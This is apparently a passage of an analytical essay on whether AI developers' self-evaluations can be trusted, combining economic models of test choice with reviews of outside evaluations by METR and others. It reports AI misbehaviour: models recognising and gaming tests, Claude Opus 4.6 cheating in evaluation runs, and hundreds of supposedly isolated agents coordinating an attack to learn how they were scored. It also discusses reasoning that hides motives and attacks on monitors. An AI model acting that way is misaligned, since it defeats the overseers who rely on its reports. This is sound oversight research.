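As before, 20% of models are dangerous, and the honest test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. This time each developer knows whether its model is dangerous. It can publish a self-test for free, but this changes nobody's mind because any developer can arrange to pass its own test. Or it can pay an outside evaluator to run the honest test and publish the result. Approval is worth 100 to the developer, and the outside test costs it 20 in fees, staff time and delay. The regulator must, perhaps by statute, approve every model that passes the outside test and no others.

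A developer that knows its model is safe expects

0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70

and applies. One that knows its model is dangerous expects

0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10

and stays away. Out of 1,000 models, the regulator approves 720 safe ones and no dangerous ones. The test never catches a dangerous model, because none is submitted, and every fail it produces is a false alarm. Its whole value lies in keeping dangerous models away.

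If the test costs only 5, a safe developer expects 85 and a dangerous one 5. Both apply, and 20 dangerous models get through. In general, if *V* is the value of approval, *c* the cost of the test, and *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub> the chances that a safe and a dangerous model pass, only safe developers apply when

*p*<sub>D</sub>*V* < *c* < *p*<sub>S</sub>*V*

which here means a cost between 10 and 90. A government that paid for everyone's outside tests would remove this deterrent, though it might have other good reasons to pay.

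The separation also depends on the regulator being bound by the test result. Suppose instead that it may decide each case on its merits, with the same 5% limit as before. If only safe developers apply, the regulator knows that every applicant's model is safe, so it treats any fail as a test error and approves the model. But then a dangerous developer can expect 100 − 20 = 80 from applying, so it would apply too, and the decision to apply would no longer separate safe developers from dangerous ones.

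A possible replacement is a balance in which a few dangerous developers apply, enough to make a fail worrying, and the regulator excuses a few fails. With these numbers, all 800 safe developers and about 5 of the 200 dangerous ones apply, and the regulator excuses one fail in nine. Only about one dangerous model gets through. In theory this is nearly as good as the binding rule, but I don't expect a real regulator to hit the balance, because if it excused slightly more than one fail in nine, every dangerous developer would gain by applying.

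Now suppose the audience is more tolerant: a group of customers who will use any model with a 25% or lower chance of being dangerous. Without any evidence, the chance is 20%, so they accept every model. Each developer publishes its free self-test and collects 100, and none spends 20 on an outside test that could only lose it customers. Customers learn nothing from the lack of an outside test, because no developer has one.

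| Audience and cost of outside test | Safe developer expects | Dangerous developer expects | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to the result, cost 20 | 70 | −10 if it applied | 720 | 0 |
| Bound to the result, cost 5 | 85 | 5 | 720 | 20 |
| Free to excuse fails, cost 20 | 71 | 0 | 729 | 1 |
| Tolerates 25% danger, cost 20 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 200 |

The tolerant customers gain much less than they could. With a limit of 25%, the harm from accepting one dangerous model equals the benefit from accepting three safe ones. Accepting everything therefore gives them a net gain of 800 − 3 × 200 = 200, whereas committing to accept only models that passed outside would give them 720. They could also treat the lack of an outside test as a sign of danger, and safe developers would then have to buy one. That outcome is consistent too, but both kinds of developer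 do worse in it, and theorists usually assume that the party who moves first can steer the audience to that party's preferred outcome.

### Which test an informed developer chooses

In that example, the developer could only take or decline the test. In Perez-Richet's model, a sender who knows for certain whether its type is high (here, safe) or low (dangerous) chooses which test to take. The receiver sees the chosen test and its result, and wants to approve only high types. If a perfect test is available, the probability ν that a high type wins approval is 1 in every equilibrium, because a safe developer that expected a lower probability would switch to the perfect test.

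That leaves open how many dangerous models pass. For the regulator with the 5% limit, developers might all choose the perfect test, or all choose the test from Bayesian persuasion that passes every safe model and 21% of dangerous ones, or all choose a test in between. The regulator learns nothing from the choice in any of these cases, because developers of dangerous models copy developers of safe ones.

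When no perfect test is available, the theory allows almost any outcome, because the audience might treat every unusual choice of test as proof that the model is dangerous. Perez-Richet tries three ways of excluding unreasonable suspicions, and all three select the outcomes in which every developer takes the test that a developer with a safe model would like best.

This need not be the most accurate test. Suppose the customers have the 25% limit and every developer must take a test that gives a score, with errors that follow a bell curve. The worst available test puts 46% of models on the wrong side of the midpoint, and the best puts 10% there. Customers hardly react to a score from the worst test, so they accept a safe model about 94% of the time. With the best test they accept it about 92% of the time, so every developer chooses the worst. If a regulator bans tests that are wrong more than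 45% of the time, a safe model has only a 90% chance of acceptance with the worst legal test, and every developer switches to the best. Perez-Richet concludes more generally that a small improvement in the available tests, or a slightly higher minimum standard, can move the choice from the least informative test to the most informative.

Hedlund (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, reaches a different conclusion about whether the choice reveals anything. In his setting the sender is only partly informed, with an estimate of the chance that the state is good that is either low or high, μ<sub>L</sub> < μ<sub>H</sub>, but never 0 or 1. The sender also gains from every small improvement in the receiver's opinion, not just from crossing a threshold. Once unreasonable suspicions on the receiver's part are excluded, either the two types of sender choose different tests,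 π<sub>L</sub> ≠ π<sub>H</sub>, so that the choice reveals what the sender knew, or they choose tests that fully reveal the state.

In a simple example, one developer puts the chance that its model is safe at 90% and another puts it at 60%. Each earns 100 times the square root of the probability that customers assign to its model being safe. If customers knew what each developer knew, the confident one would earn 94.9 and the worried one 77.5, and neither would want a test, because a test would lower its earnings on average. Since customers don't know, the confident developer has to do something that the worried one won't copy, such as agreeing to an inspection that settles the question half the time and otherwise finds nothing. If the worried developer copied this, it would earn 60 on average when the inspection settled the question, and 94.9 when it found nothing, because customers would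 mistake it for the confident one. Its expected earnings would be 77.4, slightly less than it gets by doing nothing. The confident developer expects 92.4, so it gives up 2.5 to prove its confidence, and customers learn more about the model than they would have if the developer's opinion had been public from the start.

In an earlier version, *Bayesian signaling*, Hedlund (2014) remarks that a sender might therefore want to tell the receiver what it knows, but the receiver might refuse to listen. In *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion*, Hedlund (2024) ties separation to cases like this one, where full disclosure would lower the sender's expected payoff.

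Whether an AI developer's choice of test is informative may depend on the audience. A regulator that approves or rejects is closer to the receiver in Perez-Richet's model, so dangerous developers can be expected to choose the same tests as safe ones. Investors and insurers, who adjust a price a little with each piece of news, are closer to the receiver in Hedlund's model, so the choice is more likely to be informative to them.

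Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, show that even a few intermediate options can make a difference. Their designer knows the state and may choose any rule for disclosing information about it, with no commitment made beforehand. They look for outcomes that hold up when the designer can propose something else and the audience reads the new proposal sensibly. Let *U*(*t*) be what the designer gets when the state is *t*, and *V*(*q*) the most it can get from an audience with belief *q*. For a single audience and a designer whose payoff depends only on what the audience does, an outcome is interim optimal if the audience is willing to go along with it and there is no belief *q* such that

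*V*(*q*) > *U*(*t*) for every state *t* that *q* treats as possible.

If such a belief existed, the designer could in effect say "you should believe *q*, because only someone in these states would gain from proposing this", and the audience would have reason to accept it.

They illustrate this with a prosecutor who knows whether the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at one in six and convicts if it reaches one in three, with a sentence of 20 years. A prosecutor who commits to an investigation before knowing the truth picks one that always convicts the guilty and also convicts 40% of the innocent. A prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty has no reason to change it, because it already guarantees the longest sentence available. But if the judge can also impose 30 years when the chance of guilt is at least two in three, that prosecutor will insist on a more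 searching investigation that could bring the longer sentence. In the prosecutor's best interim-optimal outcome, the judge convicts only 10% of the innocent, and the prosecutor's average payoff falls from 1 decade of prison to 0.75.

A regulator that can only approve or reject a model gains nothing from the developer's inside knowledge. If the regulator could also grant a broader licence for stronger evidence, a developer that knew its model was safe would have a reason to ask for the harder test.

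### When knowing more hurts the developer

One might expect inside knowledge to help a developer choose a favourable test. Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, compare a sender that observes a private signal before choosing a test with one that chooses in ignorance. Write *V*<sub>I</sub> for the best expected payoff of the informed sender and *V*<sub>U</sub> for that of the uninformed one. If a fully informative test is available, and the sender can blur its results as much as it likes, then

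*V*<sub>I</sub> ≤ *V*<sub>U</sub>

whatever the two parties want. An ignorant sender can already design a test that conveys anything the informed one could convey, and it doesn't have to worry about what its choice gives away.

A tester's private knowledge can make limited tests more informative. Alonso and Câmara imagine a prosecutor who knows that a defendant has a secret account in one of two countries but can investigate only one of them. The money is equally likely to be legal or corrupt, and the judge convicts only on proof. If the prosecutor privately learns which country holds the account before choosing, the chance of conviction rises from 25% to 50%. The judge also learns more, because the prosecutor investigates the right country.

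A developer that wants a pass has the opposite motive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous only in biology and another 100 only in hacking, and there is time for one perfect test in one field. A developer that doesn't know its model's weakness picks a field at random. Half of the dangerous models then fail, and a model that passes has an 11% chance of being dangerous. A developer that knows its model's weakness picks the other field and always passes. An audience that realises this learns nothing from the pass and still puts the chance of danger at 20%.

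If the audience's limit were 15%, ignorant developers would get 900 of their 1,000 models approved, while informed developers would get none approved, not even the safe ones. Informed developers would all be better off if somebody else chose the field at random.

Alonso and Câmara describe a retailer that gains by deliberately hiring salespeople who know little about its products. An AI developer might likewise prefer not to examine its system too closely before choosing a test. That would make its choice more credible, but a developer that avoids learning about a danger can't fix it.

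### Scope, pass marks and testers

The same reasoning applies to any evaluator with a stake, whether it is the developer or an outsider who saw early results before fixing the plan. If such an evaluator may leave fields out, the audience should expect it to omit those where it anticipates trouble. It can also choose methods that avoid a known problem. For example, an evaluator that knows a model misbehaves only when it can use a web browser may test the model without one and describe this as the standard setup.

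How much an omitted test should raise suspicion depends on how often evaluators with nothing to hide would also omit it. Suppose developers of dangerous models drop a customary test 60% of the time, and developers of safe models drop it 10% of the time because of deadlines or staff shortages. An audience that initially put the chance of danger at 20% should raise it to 60% on learning that the test was dropped, before seeing any results. If there is no customary test, the audience has no such baseline, and an omission is much harder to interpret.

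A seller's choice of a tough test is weaker evidence of confidence in its product than it appears. Perez-Richet describes work by the economists David Gill and Daniel Sgroi on a monopolist that knows its product's quality and chooses how tough a test to take before launch. In every equilibrium, sellers of good and bad products choose the same toughness. The audience should therefore give credit for passing a tough test, but not for choosing it.

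Developers that pick their own evaluator face a similar choice. Suppose the honest evaluator and the shading one, which turns half of its fails into passes, charge the same price, and the audience knows which is which. A regulator with a 5% limit won't accept a pass from the shading evaluator, because a model that passes still has a 12.6% chance of being dangerous. Every developer therefore goes to the honest evaluator. If the limit is 15%, the regulator accepts a pass from either. A safe model has a 95% chance of passing with the shading evaluator and only 90% with the honest one, so developers of safe models choose the shading evaluator. Developers of dangerous models choose it too, since it also raises their chance of passing. Under either limit, both kinds of developer make the same choice, so it shows how much risk the audience will accept but little about the models.

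Whoever publicly chooses a test may also run others in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that commits publicly to one experiment and may then run others privately and disclose the results selectively. Only the sender knows how many extra experiments it can run. If the audience is uncertain enough about that number, and the sender would benefit from selective disclosure after its ideal experiment, the sender does worse than it would if it could rule out the extra experiments.

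### How well the theory fits AI

None of these economists was writing about AI evaluators. Their informed parties are prosecutors, sellers, lobbyists and drug companies, so applying their results to developers is an extrapolation. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) write about AI in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, but in their theory the party with private information is the AI system, not the developer. Their results therefore bear on what people can learn about a model from a test, but not on whether to believe the company that chose the test. In their theory, a system can hide abilities by doing badly on a test but can't fake abilities it lacks. They find that a human can use tests to screen out badly aligned systems if the more capable systems are also better aligned, but that asking the more capable systems to reveal themselves is futile if they are worse aligned.

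The assumption that fits worst is that developers know whether their models are dangerous. Bergemann and colleagues observe that people discover what AI systems can do and don't specify it in advance. Uncertainty makes a large difference in the case of the costly outside test. If a developer thinks its model is safe with probability *s*, it expects

100 × (0.1 + 0.8*s*) − 20 = 80*s* − 10

from applying, so it applies whenever *s* is above 12.5%. Suppose the developer has run the honest test once in private and the model failed. It now thinks there is a 31% chance that the model is safe, expects about 15 from the outside test, and applies anyway. Only after a second, independent fail does it expect a loss and stay away. If most developers know no more than one such test can tell them, they will all apply, and the audience can infer nothing from the fact that they did.

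The theory also assumes that the audience knows exactly how the chosen test works, including how often it passes a dangerous model. Nobody knows this for AI safety tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system has an even chance of being misaligned, and would misbehave in 1% of tasks if it were. If it gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, the same 1,000 results don't change the odds. An audience that doesn't know whether the system can do this can't tell whether a developer chose a strict test or a useless one, and the developer may not know either.

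A test's price is also a weak deterrent, because it is small relative to the value of approval. If approval is worth $1 billion and an outside test costs $5 million, a developer that knows its model is dangerous will apply unless the test passes fewer than one in 200 dangerous models. The honest test passes one in ten, so its fee would have to exceed $100 million to deter that developer. A developer that can keep a fail private risks only the fee, but a published fail could also lead to lost sales and closer supervision. If these cost the dangerous developer more than about $106 million, it would not apply even at the $5 million price. A safe developer would still apply, because its risk of failing is only one in ten.

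## Developers' own tests and outside tests of AI systems

Several times since 2025, outsiders have examined an AI system that its developer had also assessed. They found mistakes and gaps in the developers' work, but they agreed with the developer where they gave an overall judgment of the risk. What they found may partly reflect their extra work and different skills, not just their independence. They also usually relied on evidence that the developer had supplied, so their agreement is only limited confirmation of the developer's judgment.

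### Why developers test their own models

A developer's most obvious advantage over outside evaluators is computing power. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the Hugging Face break-in, used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. OpenAI supplied all of it free and raised the investigators' rate limit tenfold so that they could get through the data.

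Insiders also know things that aren't written down. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues that outside researchers need to interview employees, who can tell the researchers what they are missing. The Hugging Face investigators made a newcomer's mistake when they thought that a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

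Outside reviews are slow. METR took about two months to finish its first review of an Anthropic risk report and a month to finish a later one, and both times the public was already using the models. An internal team can test a model during training, and the results can change what the developer does next.

Secrecy is another reason to keep tests in-house. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

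But the developer also wants to release its model. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch, and cut short the search for failures when competitors are close. They also describe a "familiarity blind spot" among internal testers, who are mostly adult technical professionals and look for the failures they can imagine. For example, a security researcher will recognise a manipulative prompt that a child would take for ordinary conversation.

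Williams and Scurrell argue these points from incentives and past incidents and don't measure either effect. An outside team of adult engineers would have the same blind spot, so it isn't really a problem of independence. OpenAI accepts the general worry. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for inviting outsiders, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

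### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of its outer safety filters so that the other could finish its tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two of Anthropic's own (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4). An AI agent built on Claude played users in difficult situations, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations.

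Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests, though it refused harmless requests a little more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The result for o4-mini is less clear, because they rank it with o3 in their summary but later describe it as worse than Anthropic's best models in many respects.

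A rival developer is an outside evaluator with a stake in the results. Anthropic had nothing to gain from praising OpenAI's o3, so that finding deserves a good deal of trust. Its criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made Claude look better, so safeguards against bias matter more there. The scoring model's input did not identify the model being scored, except in rare cases when that model named itself. But the scorer was Claude, and Anthropic had chosen the tests and had more experience of running them on its own models. Bowman and colleagues did not aim to compare the companies precisely, and they warn that the absolute scores are meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 opening prompts.

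The two companies may also have had a reason to be lenient with each other. They exchanged results beforehand and published on the same day, so each knew that a harsh report might provoke a harsh reply.

No release depended on the outcome, because all the models were already public. Anthropic reported that it had learned about limitations in its own models. OpenAI tested Claude for jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming, among other things. It said that its newer GPT-5 did substantially better on sycophancy and misuse, but GPT-5 came out too late for Anthropic to test, so readers had only OpenAI's own account of that improvement.

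### Reviewing a test that outsiders could not run

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. An attacker could train away its safeguards, and OpenAI could not recall it. To simulate such an attack before the release, OpenAI trained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and to do better at biology or hacking. It then tested whether they reached the level of danger that its safety policy calls "High". Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and expertise for this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments.

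OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names the reviewers as METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang. They received a draft paper, details of the training data, results from an earlier trial on another model (o4-mini), and an hour to question the paper's authors. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

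The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. By OpenAI's count it adopted nine of METR's 17, while METR counts eight and regards one more as partly addressed. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on the other three biology tests, so a finding that a model was not "High" depended heavily on ProtocolQA. METR asked for checks on the test. OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version, since an earlier one had overstated performance, and gave the retrained model practice on similar problems. The corrected test helped OpenAI's case for release and the extra practice made that case harder to establish, a mix one would hope to see from a review that aims at accuracy.

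OpenAI's internal safety group then concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, reports that the model scored below o3 overall. The reviewers had given their advice before OpenAI finished the experiments, so there is no earlier verdict to compare with the final one.

METR also could not check how OpenAI got from scores to a verdict. It asked what results would count as "High", and OpenAI answered that it weighs all the evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had registered them. Pre-registration gives readers little protection when only the developer has seen the thresholds.

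SecureBio reviewed the methods and also tested the retrained model. The model generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison, though nobody had retrained R1 in the same way. This result cast doubt on OpenAI's other conclusion, that the release would not give the public much new biological ability. OpenAI then compared its model with two other open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, found them about as capable, and kept its conclusion. OpenAI may well have been right, since both models had come out after SecureBio's tests, but it had a stake in the answer and ran the deciding comparison itself.

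### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that it was low.

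METR had the unredacted report, sample test data, and Anthropic's written answers to a checklist of assumptions. To catch misstatements, it wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers. It conducted only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. It also had to take Anthropic's word for some figures, such as estimates of how much computing had gone into different models.

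Anthropic answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to leave out its real motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic's conclusion remained the same.

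The second review followed in February and March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but this time it had two major objections. First, the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Second, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

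Anthropic had gone back to the employees who at first answered positively, and METR thought this might have pressured them to change their answers. The effect is like rerunning only the tests a model fails.

METR also drew on its own tests. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could handle, it had caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, although it had checked the two models differently. METR saw this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic had caught every kind of misbehaviour in its assessment.

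Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. The conclusion again stayed the same. It is harder to judge how much METR's agreement adds. METR (2026) acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could have observed. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, so a strong disagreement might never have become public.

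Outsiders have run tests as well as reviews. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher reported new weaknesses, but according to METR (2026), none severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise, and they also reported weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October.

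### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises. The original plan was two days at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, for a total of six days.

The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the AI agents had done and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier estimated that an investigation that also covered the causes could take weeks or months.

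For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning for the investigators to work from. The investigators noted that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simpler, broader search. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They concluded that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how their test was scored.

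Three people could not read this material in six days, because many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR reports that these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of records, and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose behaviour they were studying. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the AI analysts' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". But METR also says that the team could not have done the work in the time it had without AI.

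The human investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied mainly on AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack were also running. METR could not rule out that these analysts had lied. Using another company's model would have removed the doubt raised by this overlap, though OpenAI might have objected to sending it confidential records.

Mother Jones considers the study incomplete, which is fair. The magazine discloses that it also has a stake, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators had a different interest. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

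OpenAI wrote a separate report that drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation. The public has an inside and an outside account of the same event, but the two are not independent of each other, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked one against the other.

### Separating independence from effort and shared ideas

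When outside testers find faults that a developer's own team missed, that alone doesn't show that their independence helped. Suppose a model has ten faults, and any competent team has a 60% chance of finding each one. The first team will find six on average. A second team of equal skill will find, on average, 2.4 of the remaining four, even if it works for the same developer and wants the release just as much.

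METR's question about the chain of thought led to the most important correction in these cases, but a careful colleague at Anthropic could also have asked it. The criticism of the staff survey is more likely to have depended on the critic's independence, because the survey's result suited Anthropic and employees may be reluctant to say that their colleagues gave in to pressure. This is still a guess, since a blunt internal reviewer might have made the same criticism.

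Agreement between evaluators is just as ambiguous, because the second may be repeating the first's verdict. In the earlier examples, a model that passes the honest test once has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. A pass from a second evaluator lowers that chance to 0.3% if its errors are independent of the first's, but only to 1.6% if it repeats the first verdict half of the time and tests for itself otherwise. If it always repeats the first verdict, the chance stays at 2.7%.

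METR did more than repeat Anthropic's verdicts, but it worked largely from evidence that Anthropic had gathered, and it read drafts of the reviews by Anthropic's internal team. People who study AI risk also tend to read the same papers and worry about the same failures, and many have worked at the same few organisations. If a model can tell when it is being tested, it may mislead both Anthropic and METR in the same way. METR's agreement should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the risk, but by much less than a separate investigation with the same result would.

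Researchers could isolate the effect of independence by giving several equally skilled teams the same models, documents, computing power and time. They would randomly assign each team to answer either to the developer or to a body with no interest in the release, and no team would see another's work. Some of the models would need known faults, because otherwise nobody could tell whether stricter verdicts were more accurate or just more negative.

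Anthropic has used models with planted faults to test whether auditors can find the faults, although METR thought those in the trials cited in the pilot report were too easy to catch. Such trials measure the auditors' skill, and would reveal bias only if the auditors didn't know which models had planted faults and believed that a real release depended on their verdict.

The number of models needed depends on how strong the bias is. If the independent teams passed 10% of dangerous models and the interested teams passed 55%, like the honest and shading evaluators in the earlier example, about 20 dangerous models per group would usually be enough to show the difference. If the rates were 10% and 20%, it would take about 200 per group. A developer could hardly prepare that many convincing full-size models, but it might be able to prepare that many small ones.

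None of the exercises described here made this comparison. The pilot sabotage report came closest, because an internal Anthropic team and METR reviewed the same document. But METR read the internal team's draft near the start of its work, METR and Anthropic's staff discussed the report as they worked, and nobody assigned reviewers at random. Future reviews could remove the first problem with almost no extra work by requiring both teams to record their verdicts before seeing each other's.

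## Why an outside evaluator may also shade its verdict

An outside evaluator has no model to sell, but its verdicts can still affect its income. Economists have studied this problem mostly in auditors, product testers and credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower won't repay. In their models, an evaluator stays honest if it fears losing future business more than it wants what the client can offer today. That fear is weak when harm is rare or when a few clients supply most of the work, and both conditions are likely in AI.

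### An evaluator between the regulator and the developer

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole described an organisation with three levels. A principal, such as a company's owner, hires a supervisor to find out how productive an agent is. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it, and the agent can pay the supervisor to do so.

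In AI safety, the principal could be a regulator, the supervisor an evaluator and the agent a developer. If the evaluator has proof that a model is dangerous, and hiding that proof is worth 100 to the developer, the developer will offer up to 100. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) builds on Tirole's approach and assumes that a bribe may be worth less to the evaluator than it costs the client, because bribes are often indirect. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron was allegedly a bribe of this kind. If 100 spent by the developer is worth only 30 to the evaluator, the regulator can keep the evaluator honest by paying it at least 30 for proof of danger. No bribe is then paid, but the possibility of one still costs the regulator money. The regulator can reduce this cost by reducing what the developer stands to lose, for instance by letting it repair a failed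 model and resubmit it.

A developer can also pay an evaluator not to investigate. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. If an investigation costs the evaluator 5 and has an 18% chance of finding proof, a reward of 30 gives the evaluator an average gain of only 0.4 from investigating. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous would pay up to 18 to avoid the investigation. That payment would be worth 5.4 to the evaluator, so the two can easily strike a deal. To prevent the deal, the regulator has to raise the reward to about 58.

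If monitoring cost nothing, a reward of 30 would again be enough. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can generally ignore this kind of collusion when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Thorough AI tests are expensive, so a regulator should worry about it. The deal need not be explicit. An evaluator can accept a short timetable and a narrow scope without complaint, which leaves no suppressed result for anyone to discover later.

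### A certifier that profits by revealing little

An evaluator that takes no bribes and reports nothing false can also serve its audience badly by disclosing too little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that examines products whose quality only the seller knows and decides how much to tell buyers. In some of these markets, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

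Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. A certifier that reveals the exact value earns the most by charging a fee of 25. Sellers of products worth less than 50 then stay away, so buyers pay 25 for an uncertified product, which is the average value of those products. A seller whose product is worth exactly 50 keeps 25 with or without certification. Half of all sellers pay the fee, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller.

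The certificate could instead state only that the certifier examined the product. If every seller buys one, certified products sell for the average value, 50. Buyers assume the worst of a seller without a certificate and offer nothing. Each seller will therefore pay almost 50 to avoid that suspicion, and the certifier earns four times as much as before, although buyers learn nothing.

The certifier has a reason to exclude models that harm their buyers. Suppose a safe model is worth 100 to a buyer, a dangerous one does the buyer 100 worth of harm, and 20% of models are dangerous. A certifier that passes every model can charge at most 60 for each. One that passes only the safe models can charge 100 for each, which averages 80 across all models. But this reason disappears if the harm falls on other people. A buyer might find a model just as useful if it also helped a stranger build a biological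 weapon. The certifier could then charge 100 for every model and would gain nothing by looking for the danger.

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that Lizzeri's certifier must charge one price for all certificates. If it could charge more for better ones, it would maximise its profit by revealing everything. In the example, it could charge almost 80 to a seller whose product is worth 80 and almost 20 to one whose product is worth 20, and again earn about 50 on average. This remedy is dangerous for a safety evaluator, because charging more for better verdicts gives it a reason to inflate them.

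Vague verdicts have one advantage, since nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing (*Opacity and Honest Certification*, 2013). But producers then have no reason to improve their products, so a useful certifier has to reveal something and accept some risk of capture.

Sellers in Lizzeri's model know their own quality, but AI developers often don't. Sellers who don't know their quality have no reason to pay for a test if buyers can see who took it and every result becomes public, because on average the test can't raise the price they get. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) shows that a certifier can still profit if testing is secret and sellers may withhold the results. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and a perfect test costs 10. If buyers believed that nobody tested, they would pay 50. A seller could then test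 in secret, get 100 half the time, and otherwise say nothing and get 50, for an average of 75 before the fee. So every seller tests, and buyers, who work this out, pay 0 to a seller who says nothing. After the fee, each seller gets 40 on average instead of the 50 they would get if nobody tested.

Haghpanah and colleagues conclude that a certification industry's profits alone aren't evidence that its information benefits anyone in the market. AI safety tests can do good by keeping dangerous models off the market, a benefit their example leaves out, but the number of tests developers buy isn't evidence that the tests keep those models off the market.

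### What a good name is worth

An evaluator that is tempted to pass a dangerous model has to weigh the immediate gain, *G*, against the risk to its reputation. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes the false pass, and suppose that exposure costs the evaluator all its future business, which brings a profit of π a year. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received in a year's time. The future profits are then worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to [δ/(1 − δ)]·π. A false pass is unprofitable if

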